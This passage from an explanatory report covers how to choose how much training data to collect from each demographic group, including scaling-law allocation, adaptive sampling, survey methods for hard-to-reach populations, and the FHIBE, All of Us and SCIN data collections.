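The random halves show roughly how large a slope can arise by chance. Sex made almost no difference in the X-rays but a clear difference in the skin images, so the X-ray result does not hold for all medical images. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned only the model's last layer, the effects were much smaller, with no average slope above 0.020.

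Alloula and colleagues then tested three common explanations for why a group benefits more from extra data: it was scarce in the original training set, the original model performed badly on it, or its outcomes were very unbalanced. None held consistently. For example, patients with medical devices visible in their X-rays made up less than a quarter of the original data, but the model hardly improved for them as their share rose. Still, the second explanation has more support than they suggest. In the X-rays and the comments, though not in the skin images, the groups on which the original model performed worst tended to gain more.

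### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues' own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, depends on how a neural network represents people internally. Before giving an answer, the network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called its *latent representation*. If the lists for healthy women look like those for healthy men, and likewise for ill women and ill men, then what the last layer learns from men will also work for women. If the lists differ between women and men, the last layer needs examples from both.

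The coloured digits illustrate this. Colour does not help a network tell even digits from odd ones, and the network's representations of red and green digits were about as similar as those of two random halves of the data. It worked equally well on red digits whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. Its representations of digits below 5 and digits of 5 or more were about twice as far apart, and its accuracy on either group fell sharply as that group's share of the fine-tuning data approached zero.

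To measure separation, the researchers used *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $Z$ be the representation, $Y$ the true label and $A$ the group. The theorem assumes that, for each label $y$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(Z \mid Y=y, A=1),\ P(Z \mid Y=y, A=0)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

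Take two models that share this representation but whose last layers learned from different allocations. If $\mathrm{Acc}'$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''$ are their overall accuracies, averaged equally over the two labels, and the subscript $a$ marks accuracy on one group, then

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'_a - \mathrm{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\mathrm{Acc}' - \mathrm{Acc}''|$$

If the model represents the groups in nearly the same way, changing their shares of the training data can change a group's accuracy only slightly more than it changes overall accuracy. Among people with the same label, the group's representations differ from everyone's by at most $\varepsilon$, so each model's accuracy on the group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. Between two models, the difference in group accuracy can therefore exceed the difference in overall accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$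 is 0.03 and the two models' overall accuracies differ by 1 point, their accuracies on the group differ by at most 7 points.

The theorem sets a limit but doesn't predict the size of the effect. For most groups in the X-rays and comments, the calculated limit was between 0 and 25 points, far above most of the actual changes. For the skin images it was over 50 points, partly because small samples make groups look more different than they are. The distance used is also an average of distances measured separately for each number in the representation, so it can miss differences in how the numbers combine.

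The better evidence for using separation as a predictor comes from experiments in which the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. Groups that were further apart in the original model's representation were more sensitive to their share of the data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93, though each is based on only a handful of attributes. In a preliminary test of whether separation causes this sensitivity, they trained an X-ray model to make its representations of different groups more alike. The average slope of accuracy against a group's share of the data fell from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so this is not yet a useful remedy.

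### Two radiology models

Alloula and colleagues then tried the method on CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two general-purpose radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. In both models, the most separated groups were those defined by how the X-ray was taken, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Under the hypothesis, developers should therefore balance the fine-tuning data by imaging method first.

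In the experiments, balancing the training data by view or scanner type raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race barely changed it. A frontal and a side view show the same disease differently, so it makes sense that a model needs examples of both.

This may also explain much of the conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues. They started with models that had not been trained on any chest X-rays, while Alloula and colleagues started with models already trained on X-rays of both sexes. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, a group's share of the data mattered far more. Larrazabal and colleagues also averaged their results over 14 conditions, while Alloula and colleagues studied only one of these. Sex may affect the appearance of some conditions more than others.

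All these experiments kept the total number of images fixed, so each added image of a woman replaced one of a man. A flat slope therefore means that an image of a woman improves the model for women about as much as an image of a man does. More images of either could still help.

Alloula and colleagues list other limits of their study, which covered only yes-or-no tasks and pairs of groups, some of them very coarse. A model that is insensitive to the balance of White and non-White patients may still need more data from a particular ethnic group within either category. Their method also does not find the best share of the training data for each group. They warn that organisations could use the findings as an excuse not to invest in data from marginalised people. The average slopes give little support to that excuse for a tail population, because slopes were about twice as steep near the extremes,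 such as between 0% and 10%, as over the whole range.

### A test before collecting

Developers can find out which case applies to their own model with a fairly small experiment. They first need to check a sample of the group's labels, since more data cannot cure wrong ones. They then set aside some members of the group for testing and train several versions of the model:

1. one on the current training data;
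2. one with extra records from the group;
3. one with the same number of extra records from other people;
4. one on the current data, but with a more flexible type of model.

They should repeat each version with different random samples and compare all the versions on the same test members. If no new records are available yet, they can hold back some existing ones and add them back in versions 2 and 3.

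| What reduces the group's error | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the group, but not from others | Variance that only the group's data can reduce | Recruit from the group |
| Records from anyone | Variance that all data reduce | Collect whichever good records are cheapest |
| A more flexible model, but not more records | Bias | Change the model |
| None of these | Probably noise | Record more information about each person |

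Suppose the current error is 24%. If adding 300 more members of the group reduces it to 19%, while adding 300 other people reduces it only to 23%, recruiting from the group is more useful. More than one row can apply, and a flexible model may need more data before it shows any benefit. Developers should also run the test separately for missed cases and false alarms, because more data affected the income model's two gaps differently.

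Measuring latent separation takes less computation because it requires no retraining, and it can help developers decide which of many attributes to test first. But it is least reliable for very small groups. In the skin images, even random halves appeared more than 0.25 apart. At least the measure errs towards collecting more data, since it makes a small group look more distinct than it is. If a group has only nine images, neither method will be reliable, and developers will have to recruit a pilot sample before they can tell whether a larger one would help.

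## How many examples should come from each group?

Developers who find that a group's own records improve a model still have to decide how many to collect. Neyman answered a similar question for surveys in 1934, when he worked out how to divide a fixed number of interviews between the groups in a population.

### Neyman's allocation

Suppose a city wants to estimate how much its residents spend on medicine in an average year. In a group that makes up 90% of residents, spending has a standard deviation of $100. In the other 10%, it has a standard deviation of $300. The surveyors interview people at random within each group, then combine the two averages in proportion to population. If they interview only a small part of each group, the variance of their estimate is

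$$\sum_g \frac{\gamma_g^2 S_g^2}{n_g}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population, $S_g$ is its standard deviation and $n_g$ is the number of interviews. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\gamma_g S_g$. Here the products are 90 and 30, so the small group should supply 25% of the interviews. If spending varied equally in both groups, it should supply only 10%.

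This allocation is best for estimating one number for the whole city. A prediction model needs a different allocation because it has to be right about individual people.

### A scaling law for each group

Rolf and colleagues describe how a model's error on a group depends on the training data:

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

- $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p}$ is the error that only the group's own data can reduce. The number of training examples from the group is $n_g$, the constant $\sigma_g^2$ sets the size of this error, and $p$ sets how fast it falls. If $p$ is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples, and if $p$ is 1, it takes twice as many.
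- $\tau_g^2 n^{-q}$ is the error that data from anyone can reduce. The total number of examples is $n$, and $\tau_g^2$ and $q$ play the same roles as $\sigma_g^2$ and $p$.
- $\delta_g$ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data.

For example, suppose a linear model predicts blood pressure from age and weight, which have the same effects in two groups with different baselines. Records from either group help estimate the effects, but only a group's own records help estimate its baseline. Rolf and colleagues show that $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in this case.

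The overall error is the average of the group risks weighted by population share. If the total $n$ is fixed, the allocation affects only the error that depends on each group's own data. Writing $\alpha_g$ for the group's share of the training set, so that $n_g = \alpha_g n$, developers need to minimise

$$\sum_g \gamma_g \sigma_g^2\, \alpha_g^{-p}$$

At the minimum, replacing an example from one group with an example from another brings no gain. The benefit of a little more data, $p\,\gamma_g \sigma_g^2\, \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$, must therefore be equal in every group. Solving for $\alpha_g$ gives

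$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where the sum runs over all groups. The formula requires $p$ to be the same for each of them.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and has the same $\sigma_g$ as everyone else. If $p$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, and the group should supply 0.215 / (0.215 + 0.932), or about 19% of the data. If $p$ is 1, it should supply 25%. For the 1% group in the city from the first section, the figures are about 4.5% and 9%.

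If answers vary equally within both groups, Neyman's rule would give the group that makes up 10% of the population only 10% of the interviews. In a survey, the errors in the two groups' averages partly cancel when surveyors combine them, so a small group's error matters very little. This doesn't apply to diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis for one patient doesn't cancel a wrong diagnosis for another.

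The next table uses 10,000 training examples, with $p$ at 0.5 and $\sigma_g^2$ at 5 for both groups. It leaves out the parts of the error that the allocation doesn't affect.

| Small group's share of data | Small group's error | Majority's error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (its population share) | 15.8% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 19% (lowest overall error) | 11.5% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| 50% (equal numbers) | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

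Raising the small group's share of the training data from 10% to 19% hardly changes the overall error, but it removes more than a quarter of the small group's error. Rolf and colleagues prove that if $\sigma_g$ is the same for every group, any group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share. Even developers who care only about average accuracy therefore have a reason to over-represent small groups.

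### When some examples cost more

Rolf and colleagues leave out cost, but people in small groups are often more expensive to recruit. Their derivation extends to this case if developers have a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of examples. Let $c_g$ be the price of one example from group $g$. The benefit of a little more data per dollar must now be equal in every group, which gives

$$n_g \propto \left(\frac{\gamma_g \sigma_g^2}{c_g}\right)^{1/(p+1)}$$

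This extension leaves out the part of the error that data from any group can reduce. If that part is large, developers should buy somewhat more of the cheaper examples, because a larger total dataset reduces error for every group.

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and an example from the 10% group costs five times as much as one from the majority. The group's most efficient share then falls from 19% to about 7%, less than its share of the population. The most efficient share equals the population share when the price ratio is $((1-\gamma_g)/\gamma_g)^p$, which is $\sqrt{9} = 3$ here. For a 1% group that ratio is about 10, so rarer groups are worth over-representing up to a higher price ratio.

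### Serving the worst-off group instead

Developers who care more about the group that the model serves worst than about the average would look for the allocation that minimises the largest group risk. With two groups, this is usually the allocation that makes their errors equal. In the table above, it is an even split, and it would still be one if the small group were 1% of the population, because the calculation doesn't use population shares.

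The two aims diverge further when prices differ. Suppose the budget would buy 10,000 majority examples, and examples from the 10% group cost five times as much. The most efficient purchase is about 570 examples from the small group and 7,170 from the majority, which gives errors of 21% for the small group and 6% for the majority. Buying equal numbers would mean about 1,670 examples from each group and an error of 12% for both, cutting the small group's error by 9 points but doubling the majority's.

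No formula can settle which of these is better. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, suggest that developers state their priorities openly as a weight on each group's performance. This weight replaces $\gamma_g$ in the formula for $\alpha_g^*$. For example, counting each member of the 10% group three times would raise the group's best share from 19% to 32% when prices are equal.

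### What the curves look like on real data

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets. For each one, they fixed the training set size, varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, and repeated every allocation ten times with different random samples. They then added runs with other training set sizes and fitted the scaling law, letting $p$ differ between groups.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Fitted $p$ |
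|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the thing pictured moves by air or land | Animals / vehicles | 0.47 / 0.54 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Aged 55 or over / under 55 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| Goodreads | A reviewer's rating of a book | History / fantasy | 0.07 / 0.02 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns a course certificate | Secondary education or less / more | 0.14 / 0.07 |
| Adult | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Women / men | 0.02 / 0.21 |

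For CIFAR-4, in which animals counted as 10% of the population, overall error rose sharply when they made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. For the skin images, it rose sharply when less than 20% of the training images came from older patients. Between such extremes, overall error stayed fairly flat in all five datasets, but each group's error could change considerably. Developers can therefore often reduce error for the worse-served group without raising overall error much.

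Only CIFAR-4 has exponents near the 0.5 used in the worked example. The efficiency argument for over-representing small groups is much weaker in the other datasets, since if $p$ were 0.1, the formula would give a 10% group just 12% of the data. In Goodreads, Mooc and Adult, the fitted $\tau_g$ was also larger than $\sigma_g$ for every group, which suggests that the total number of examples mattered a good deal. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that performance for some groups barely depends on their share of the data. However, the exponents are rough estimates, because quite different combinations of parameters can fit the same curve.

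More data can sometimes hurt, though the law also assumes that it never does. ISIC combines several studies, and Rolf and colleagues left one of them, SONIC, out of their main tests. All of SONIC's lesions were benign, and coloured dots made its images easy to recognise. In a separate test, SONIC supplied 7,401 of 16,965 training images, and removing them raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

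A flat curve also means that developers don't have to hit the best allocation exactly. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealised model for about 118,000 mixes of four groups, giving each group equal weight in testing. Training on equal numbers from each group gave an accuracy of 0.921. A tenth of the mixes, some of them very uneven, reached 0.918 or more. When Pan and colleagues trained real models on 343 mixes from each of four datasets, many uneven mixes again did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

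They also calculate which change to an existing mix would raise accuracy fastest. For three unbalanced starting mixes, following this calculation improved models faster than moving straight towards balance. But they chose those three because their theory predicted a clear difference, so the gains are likely to be smaller in general.

### A pilot with book reviews

Developers rarely know the scaling law's parameters in advance, but they can estimate them from a pilot sample. Rolf and colleagues tried this on Goodreads reviews from two genres, 38% of which were history reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, trained models on many subsets of this pilot, and fitted the law to the results. They then calculated the allocation that should minimise the larger of the two genres' errors, and used it to draw new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews. They ran ten trials, each with a new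 pilot.

At every size, the recommended allocation gave a lower worst-group error on average than equal numbers or population shares, and it didn't raise the overall error. But results varied widely between trials, and the recommendation was unstable.

| Size of new training set | Recommended share of history reviews, across ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
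| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

History is the smaller genre, but its best share of the training data was far below 38%. Fantasy ratings were harder to predict, and a model trained mostly on fantasy reviews could predict history ratings fairly well.

For a new dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the recommendation was close to useless: the recommended share of history reviews was almost zero based on one pilot and 82% based on another. Small errors in a fitted exponent have a larger effect when developers extrapolate that far. Rolf and colleagues advise treating the result as one signal among many, especially when the new sample will be much larger than the pilot.

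Collecting data in batches reduces the need to extrapolate. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) fits an error curve for each group, updates the curves as new data arrive, and calculates what to buy next, allowing the price of an example to differ between groups. In the paper's tests, this produced lower error and smaller gaps between groups than buying equal amounts for every group or bringing all groups up to the same size, even when the curves were unreliable.

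### Sampling the worst-served group

Developers can also do without curves altogether. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simple loop:

1. Train an initial model.
2. Measure its error on each group, using a separate comparison set.
3. Draw a new example from the group with the highest error and adjust the model slightly to fit it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take the average of all the models along the way.

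As a group improves, another may become the worst, and the sampling moves to that one. Abernethy and colleagues prove that this works for models such as linear and logistic regression, whose training has no misleading low points to get stuck in. After $T$ rounds, the expected error on the worst-served group exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}} + 2\mathcal{R}$$

Here $W$ is how far the model's parameters can move, $L$ is how steeply the error can change, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a bound on how wrong the measured group errors can be. Quadrupling the number of rounds $T$ halves $WL/\sqrt{T}$, but adding rounds cannot reduce $\mathcal{R}$, which depends on the size of the smallest group in the comparison set. Developers therefore have to recruit enough members of a tail population for measurement as well as for training.

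Abernethy and colleagues tested the method by resampling existing datasets. The largest contained 101,766 hospital records of diabetes patients, which a model used to predict who would return to hospital. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced errors on held-out data for the two oldest age groups, although there was little room for improvement. In two smaller datasets, the worst group's error fell, but other groups' errors typically rose.

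If a group's first few examples happen to be easy, the loop may measure a low error and never sample that group again. To correct for this, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, add a margin of uncertainty to each group's measured error, which is larger for groups with fewer examples. They also force the loop to sample any group whose count falls too far behind. In simulations, their method converged on the right mixture, while a version without these corrections often settled on the wrong one.

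Shekhar and colleagues then tried the method on census records and photographs of faces. In the census records, a logistic regression predicted income least accurately for White men, who already made up 63% of the data. Adaptive sampling did no better there than drawing people in their existing proportions, though with small samples it clearly beat drawing equal numbers from each group. In the photographs, a model that predicted people's sex was least accurate for Asian people, who made up only 14% of the images, and adaptive sampling clearly beat both alternatives.

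### When the worst-served group cannot improve

Now suppose clinics recorded the wrong diagnosis at random for 20% of group A and 2% of group B. Even a perfect model would disagree with the records at those rates. Suppose also that the rest of each group's error is $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training records from group $g$. With 100 records from each group, the error is 30% for A and 12% for B. The developers can afford 2,400 more records.

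| How they spend the budget | Group A's error | Group B's error |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the worst-served group | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Equally on both groups | 22.8% | 4.8% |

The adaptive method never collects a record from group B, because A's error cannot fall below 20%. It lowers A's error by 0.8 percentage points but forgoes a 7.2-point reduction in B's.

Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that a group that is hard to predict accurately can take up most of the sampling. To limit this, they draw some examples from the whole population, with a probability that developers choose. Shekhar and colleagues instead test statistically whether a group's accuracy is still rising, and sample less from groups that have stopped improving. In a simulation with one group that could not improve, this raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points and left the worst-group accuracy about the same.

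Cai and colleagues go further with a program that, at each step, buys data from the group with the largest expected weighted gain per dollar, whether or not that group is worst off. They compared this with worst-group sampling in a simulation of genetic risk scores, which estimate a person's chance of developing a disease from their DNA. They made the simulated disease easier to predict in people of African descent, the opposite of the usual pattern. Worst-group sampling spent the entire budget on people of European descent, even though their scores had almost stopped improving by the end, and missed much larger gains for people of African descent.

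Maximising gains can also leave some groups out. In another of their examples, developers have a budget of 1,000 to label satellite images from four countries. An image costs 2 in one country and 1 in the others, and images from each country somewhat improve performance in the rest. The plan with the best average performance buys 500 images from each of two countries and none from the other two. It scores 25.5 in the countries it samples and 17.3 in the others, while worst-group sampling scores 18.8 in all four. A developer who finds this gap unacceptable can give the neglected countries more weight or set a minimum number of images for each.

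None of these methods corrects wrong labels. Random mistakes raise a group's measured error, so worst-group sampling collects more of its faulty records. Consistent mistakes can have the opposite effect, because a model that learns to repeat them will appear accurate, as in the city whose doctors missed a third of cases, and the program will sample other groups instead. Developers should audit a sample of each group's labels before they use measured errors to allocate the budget.

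## How is data collected from people who are hard to reach?

Survey statisticians have spent decades developing ways to reach people whom ordinary samples mostly miss, such as small minorities and drug users, because health agencies need figures on them. Their methods try to give each person a known probability of selection. If a city survey includes one in 20 members of a group and one in 200 other residents, each sampled member represents 20 people and each other sampled resident represents 200. Weighting the answers by those numbers keeps the uneven sampling from skewing the citywide averages. Most data collection for machine learning relies on volunteers instead, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to volunteer.

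### Oversampling and the price of screening

Statisticians often divide a population into non-overlapping parts called *strata*. *Oversampling* means drawing a larger fraction of some strata than of others. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for example, interviews and examines a random sample of Americans. *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Kambara, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 2017 to March 2020 NHANES oversampled Black, Hispanic and Asian people, people on low incomes, children under 12 and people aged 80 or over.

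Oversampling is cheap when a list shows who belongs to the group. Population registers record age, for instance, but not skin tone. Without a list, interviewers have to contact people at random and ask. To find $n$ members of a group that makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population, when a fraction $r$ of the people they contact respond, they need about

$$\text{contacts} = \frac{n}{\gamma \times r}$$

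Finding 500 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population takes 50,000 contacts if everyone answers. If only 51% answer, as in the 2017–2020 interviews for NHANES, a US health survey, it takes about 98,000. At the survey's 2021–2023 response rate of 34.6%, it takes about 145,000. Even if everyone answers, at a hypothetical $5 per contact, screening costs $250,000, or $500 for each member found, before the first interview.

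The search is cheaper if the group is concentrated in certain areas. Suppose half of the city's 10,000 members live in districts that hold a tenth of its residents. The group makes up 5% of those districts and about 0.56% of the rest of the city. If screening is the main cost, the most precise plan samples each area at a rate proportional to the square root of the group's share there. The group's share is nine times as high in those districts, so interviewers should screen them at three times the rate used elsewhere. With 30,000 contacts, they find 500 members, 375 in those districts and 125 in the rest of the city.

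The saving is smaller than it looks because each of the 125 people has to count three times as much as each of the 375, and unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The 500 people give about the same precision as 375 equally weighted people would, so the *effective sample size* is about 375. The plan needs 80 contacts per effective member, compared with 100 for plain screening. Interviewers could find 500 members with 10,000 contacts by ignoring the rest of the city, but they would learn nothing about the half of the group that lives there.

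### Sampling places instead of people

Some groups live all over a city but meet in known places. In *time-and-place sampling*, researchers list the venues and hours that attract members, such as Sunday morning at a particular church. They pick some of these times and places at random, go there, and invite every fifth or tenth person who arrives. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used the method to recruit gay and bisexual men for HIV surveys.

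Someone who visits a venue four times a month is four times as likely to be sampled there as someone who visits once, so researchers ask people how often they attend and give the frequent visitor a quarter of the other's weight. But people who never visit a listed venue have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. If illness keeps some members of the group at home, the sample will be healthier than the group as a whole.

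*Adaptive cluster sampling*, which the statistician Steven Thompson proposed in 1990, suits groups whose members live close together in places that nobody has mapped. Researchers visit a random sample of areas. Wherever they find members of the group, they also visit the neighbouring areas, and they continue outwards until they find no more.

Suppose a town has 400 blocks, and all 400 members of a group live in a rectangle of ten blocks, 40 to a block. Researchers start with 40 random blocks, one of which falls inside the rectangle. They add the other nine blocks in the rectangle and the 14 that border it, for a total of 63. Dividing 400 members by 63 blocks and scaling up to the whole town would give an estimate of about 2,540 members, which is too high because the search deliberately went where the members were. The correct method averages over only the original 40 blocks and gives each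 one the average count of its cluster. One block then counts as 40 and the others as zero, an average of one per block, which gives the right total of 400.

This estimate is right on average, but it varies a lot. About a third of the time, none of the first 40 blocks falls inside the rectangle and the researchers find nobody. They also can't know in advance how many blocks they will have to visit. The method has an advantage for developers who mainly want training examples, because a single block inside the rectangle leads to all 400 people.

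### Respondent-driven sampling

Members of a stigmatised group may avoid both interviewers and public venues, but they usually know one another. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced *respondent-driven sampling* in 1997 to make use of this. To begin, researchers interview a few members and give each a few coupons, often three, to pass on to others in the group. Participants receive one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit. Recruits get coupons too, and recruitment continues until the sample is large enough.

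People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers ask everyone how many other members they know and weight each person by the inverse of that number. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s number of contacts, the estimated share of the group with some trait $A$ is

$$\hat{p}_A = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} 1/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Suppose 300 people take part and half of them have a regular doctor. Those with a doctor each know 20 other members, and those without each know 5. Dividing the 150 people in each group by the number of members each person knows gives 7.5 and 30. The estimated share with a regular doctor is therefore 7.5 / (7.5 + 30), or 20%, instead of the 50% in the raw sample.

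The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Contacts are mutual, so that anyone who could recruit a person could also be that person's recruit.
- Chains of acquaintance connect the whole group.
- People report their number of contacts accurately.
- They pass their coupons to contacts at random, and not to close friends or to whoever needs the money.
- The chains are long enough for the choice of starting members to stop mattering, while the sample remains small compared with the group.

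Even when all of this holds, the estimates can be poor. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on 85 real social networks in which they knew everyone's traits. The average estimate was close to the truth, but individual estimates varied much more than researchers had assumed, and the usual confidence intervals were far too narrow. Friends tend to resemble each other, so a chain of referrals that enters a group of similar people can stay there for a long time. If this makes the variance ten times that of a random sample of the same size, 500 interviews give an estimate only as precise as a random sample of 50 would.

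McCreesh and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling*, tested the method in rural Uganda, where an earlier study had collected data on all 2,402 male heads of household. They recruited 927 of these men. The sample resembled the population in most respects but had too few younger and better-off men. Weighting brought only about a third of the estimates closer to the truth, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value between 50% and 74% of the time. So the method is good at finding people, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to measure how common a disease is.

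### FHIBE: photographs for pay

Sony AI built FHIBE, a collection of images of people who gave consent, to test computer-vision models for bias. Xiang and colleagues hired data vendors, who recruited people online to submit up to ten photographs of themselves and describe their own age, ancestry and appearance. The final version has 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. Xiang and colleagues told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others, in case anyone felt pressured, so the vendors could not use respondent-driven sampling.

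The researchers published little more than a third of the 28,703 images they bought. They rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for not meeting the specification, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because they suspected the sender was not the person pictured. Afterwards they searched by hand for 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and found 14 online, which suggests that about 3.5% of the remaining people were still suspect.

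The images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000. That comes to roughly $74 per published image, or $383 per person, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. By comparison, GeoDE, a collection of 61,940 images that does not feature people, cost $1.08 per image.

The result reverses the usual geography of image datasets:

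| Region | Share of FHIBE images |
|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% |
| North America | 6.0% |
| Europe | 4.4% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% |

Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that crowdsourcing missed its target of roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, leaving too few older people and too few people with lighter skin. Fraud checks made these shortages worse because the removed images more often showed older people, people with lighter skin and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Only 0.3% of the images come from the world's poorest countries, and about 450 images come from Europe. Vendors also had to exclude residents of mainland China and four American states, including California and Texas, and anyone who failed a short English test.

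FHIBE cannot fill a gap in training data, because its licence allows developers to use it only for evaluation or to train tools that detect or reduce bias. In tests with it across eight vision tasks, models tended to do best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. CLIP, a model that links images with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" pronouns but 38% of those who use "she". When asked what crime a person had committed, BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, was more likely to give toxic answers if the person had African or Asian ancestry.

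The results of a fairness test can depend heavily on how its images were collected. Programs that locate people in an image were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin in FACET, the fairness benchmark built from licensed photographs. For one program, the difference in FHIBE disappeared among images that showed most of the body. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame. Most models did better on FHIBE than on web-scraped test sets, so they probably fail more often on ordinary pictures than their FHIBE results suggest.

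### All of Us: volunteers for a health programme

All of Us, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is far larger. It collects surveys, medical records, blood samples and DNA from adults, with a focus on groups that medical research has neglected. People can join through its website, at outreach events or through hospitals and community health centres. *Additive and Multiplicative Effects of Socially Stigmatized Identities Using Linear Regression* reports more than 340 recruitment locations. *Access to oral health care and its social determinants across the lifespan* notes that the programme doesn't draw a random sample. The programme also excludes people who are in prison at the time of enrolment or who cannot consent.

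In June 2026 the programme released data on more than 747,000 people, including 535,000 whole genomes. According to NIH (2026), 86% of participants come from groups that research has historically underrepresented. The definition includes women and older adults, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* (Borza, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the census with about 270,000 adults who were recruited between 2017 and 2022 and had a link to a particular healthcare site.

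| Group | All of Us | US adults aged 20 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.8% | 13.2% |
| Hispanic | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Asian | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Men | 38.5% | 49.1% |
| Aged 20 to 44 | 30.0% | 44.3% |

Young Asian men are scarce in several ways at once, although even this subset of the data has 10,203 Asian participants.

The volunteers also differ from the US population in ways this comparison doesn't show. Kambara and colleagues compared 310,533 of them with 16,639 adults from NHANES. The volunteers were better educated, more likely to have health insurance and less likely to smoke or drink, yet they rated their own health worse. Recruiting through hospitals and clinics probably explains some of this, since sick people go there more often.

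Borza and colleagues asked whether the programme could have done better with the same sites. Their simulation divides a limited amount of recruitment staff time among 50 sites. At each step, it uses past enrolment to estimate who is likely to join at each site, then moves staff to the sites whose recruits would bring the cohort closest to its goals. One goal was to match the census, which would mean about 37% of participants came from racial or ethnic minorities. The other was to have equal numbers in every group, which conflicts with the first because it would raise that share to 90%. All of Us aimed for 45%. Moving staff brought the simulated cohort closer to both goals. Real sites cannot gain and lose staff so freely, but the approach costs little because it uses enrolment records that the programme already has.

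Funding is now the tighter limit. NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects a budget of $122 million for the 2027 financial year, nearly 80% less than in 2023. The programme has already reduced enrolment and data collection and delayed its plans for children. *Advancing Cross-NIH Science Through Shared Genomic and Real-World Data Infrastructure* (Denny, 2026) still listed one million participants by the end of 2026 as a goal, but enrolment has reached only about 888,000. One of this year's priorities is to have more than 300,000 existing participants actively engaged. For studies of how disease develops, this may be more useful than enrolling new people, because participants who stop responding leave gaps in the later years of data.

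### Search advertisements for skin conditions

Hospital records miss people who never see a doctor, but many of those people look up their symptoms online. Ward, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, used search advertisements to build the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN). They chose 3,000 search terms, such as "rash pictures", and showed the advertisements to American adults who searched for those terms on a phone. Anyone who clicked could read about the project, consent, and upload up to three photographs.

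Over 251 days, about 657,000 people saw an advertisement, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749 sent pictures. After removing spam, duplicates and unsafe images, Ward and colleagues kept 5,033 contributions containing 10,408 images. Over half of the conditions had begun within the past week, and less than 5% were growths or tumours, which make up the bulk of most skin datasets from clinics. The advertisements therefore worked very well for collecting images of conditions that clinical datasets lack.

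They were less good at filling gaps in which people were represented. Among contributors who gave their details, two thirds were women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian people were all underrepresented compared with the US population. Fewer than 1.5% of contributors, or at most 75 people, had one of the three darkest skin tones on the ten-point Monk scale. That figure is uncertain because an annotator in the United States and another in India rated the same pictures differently.

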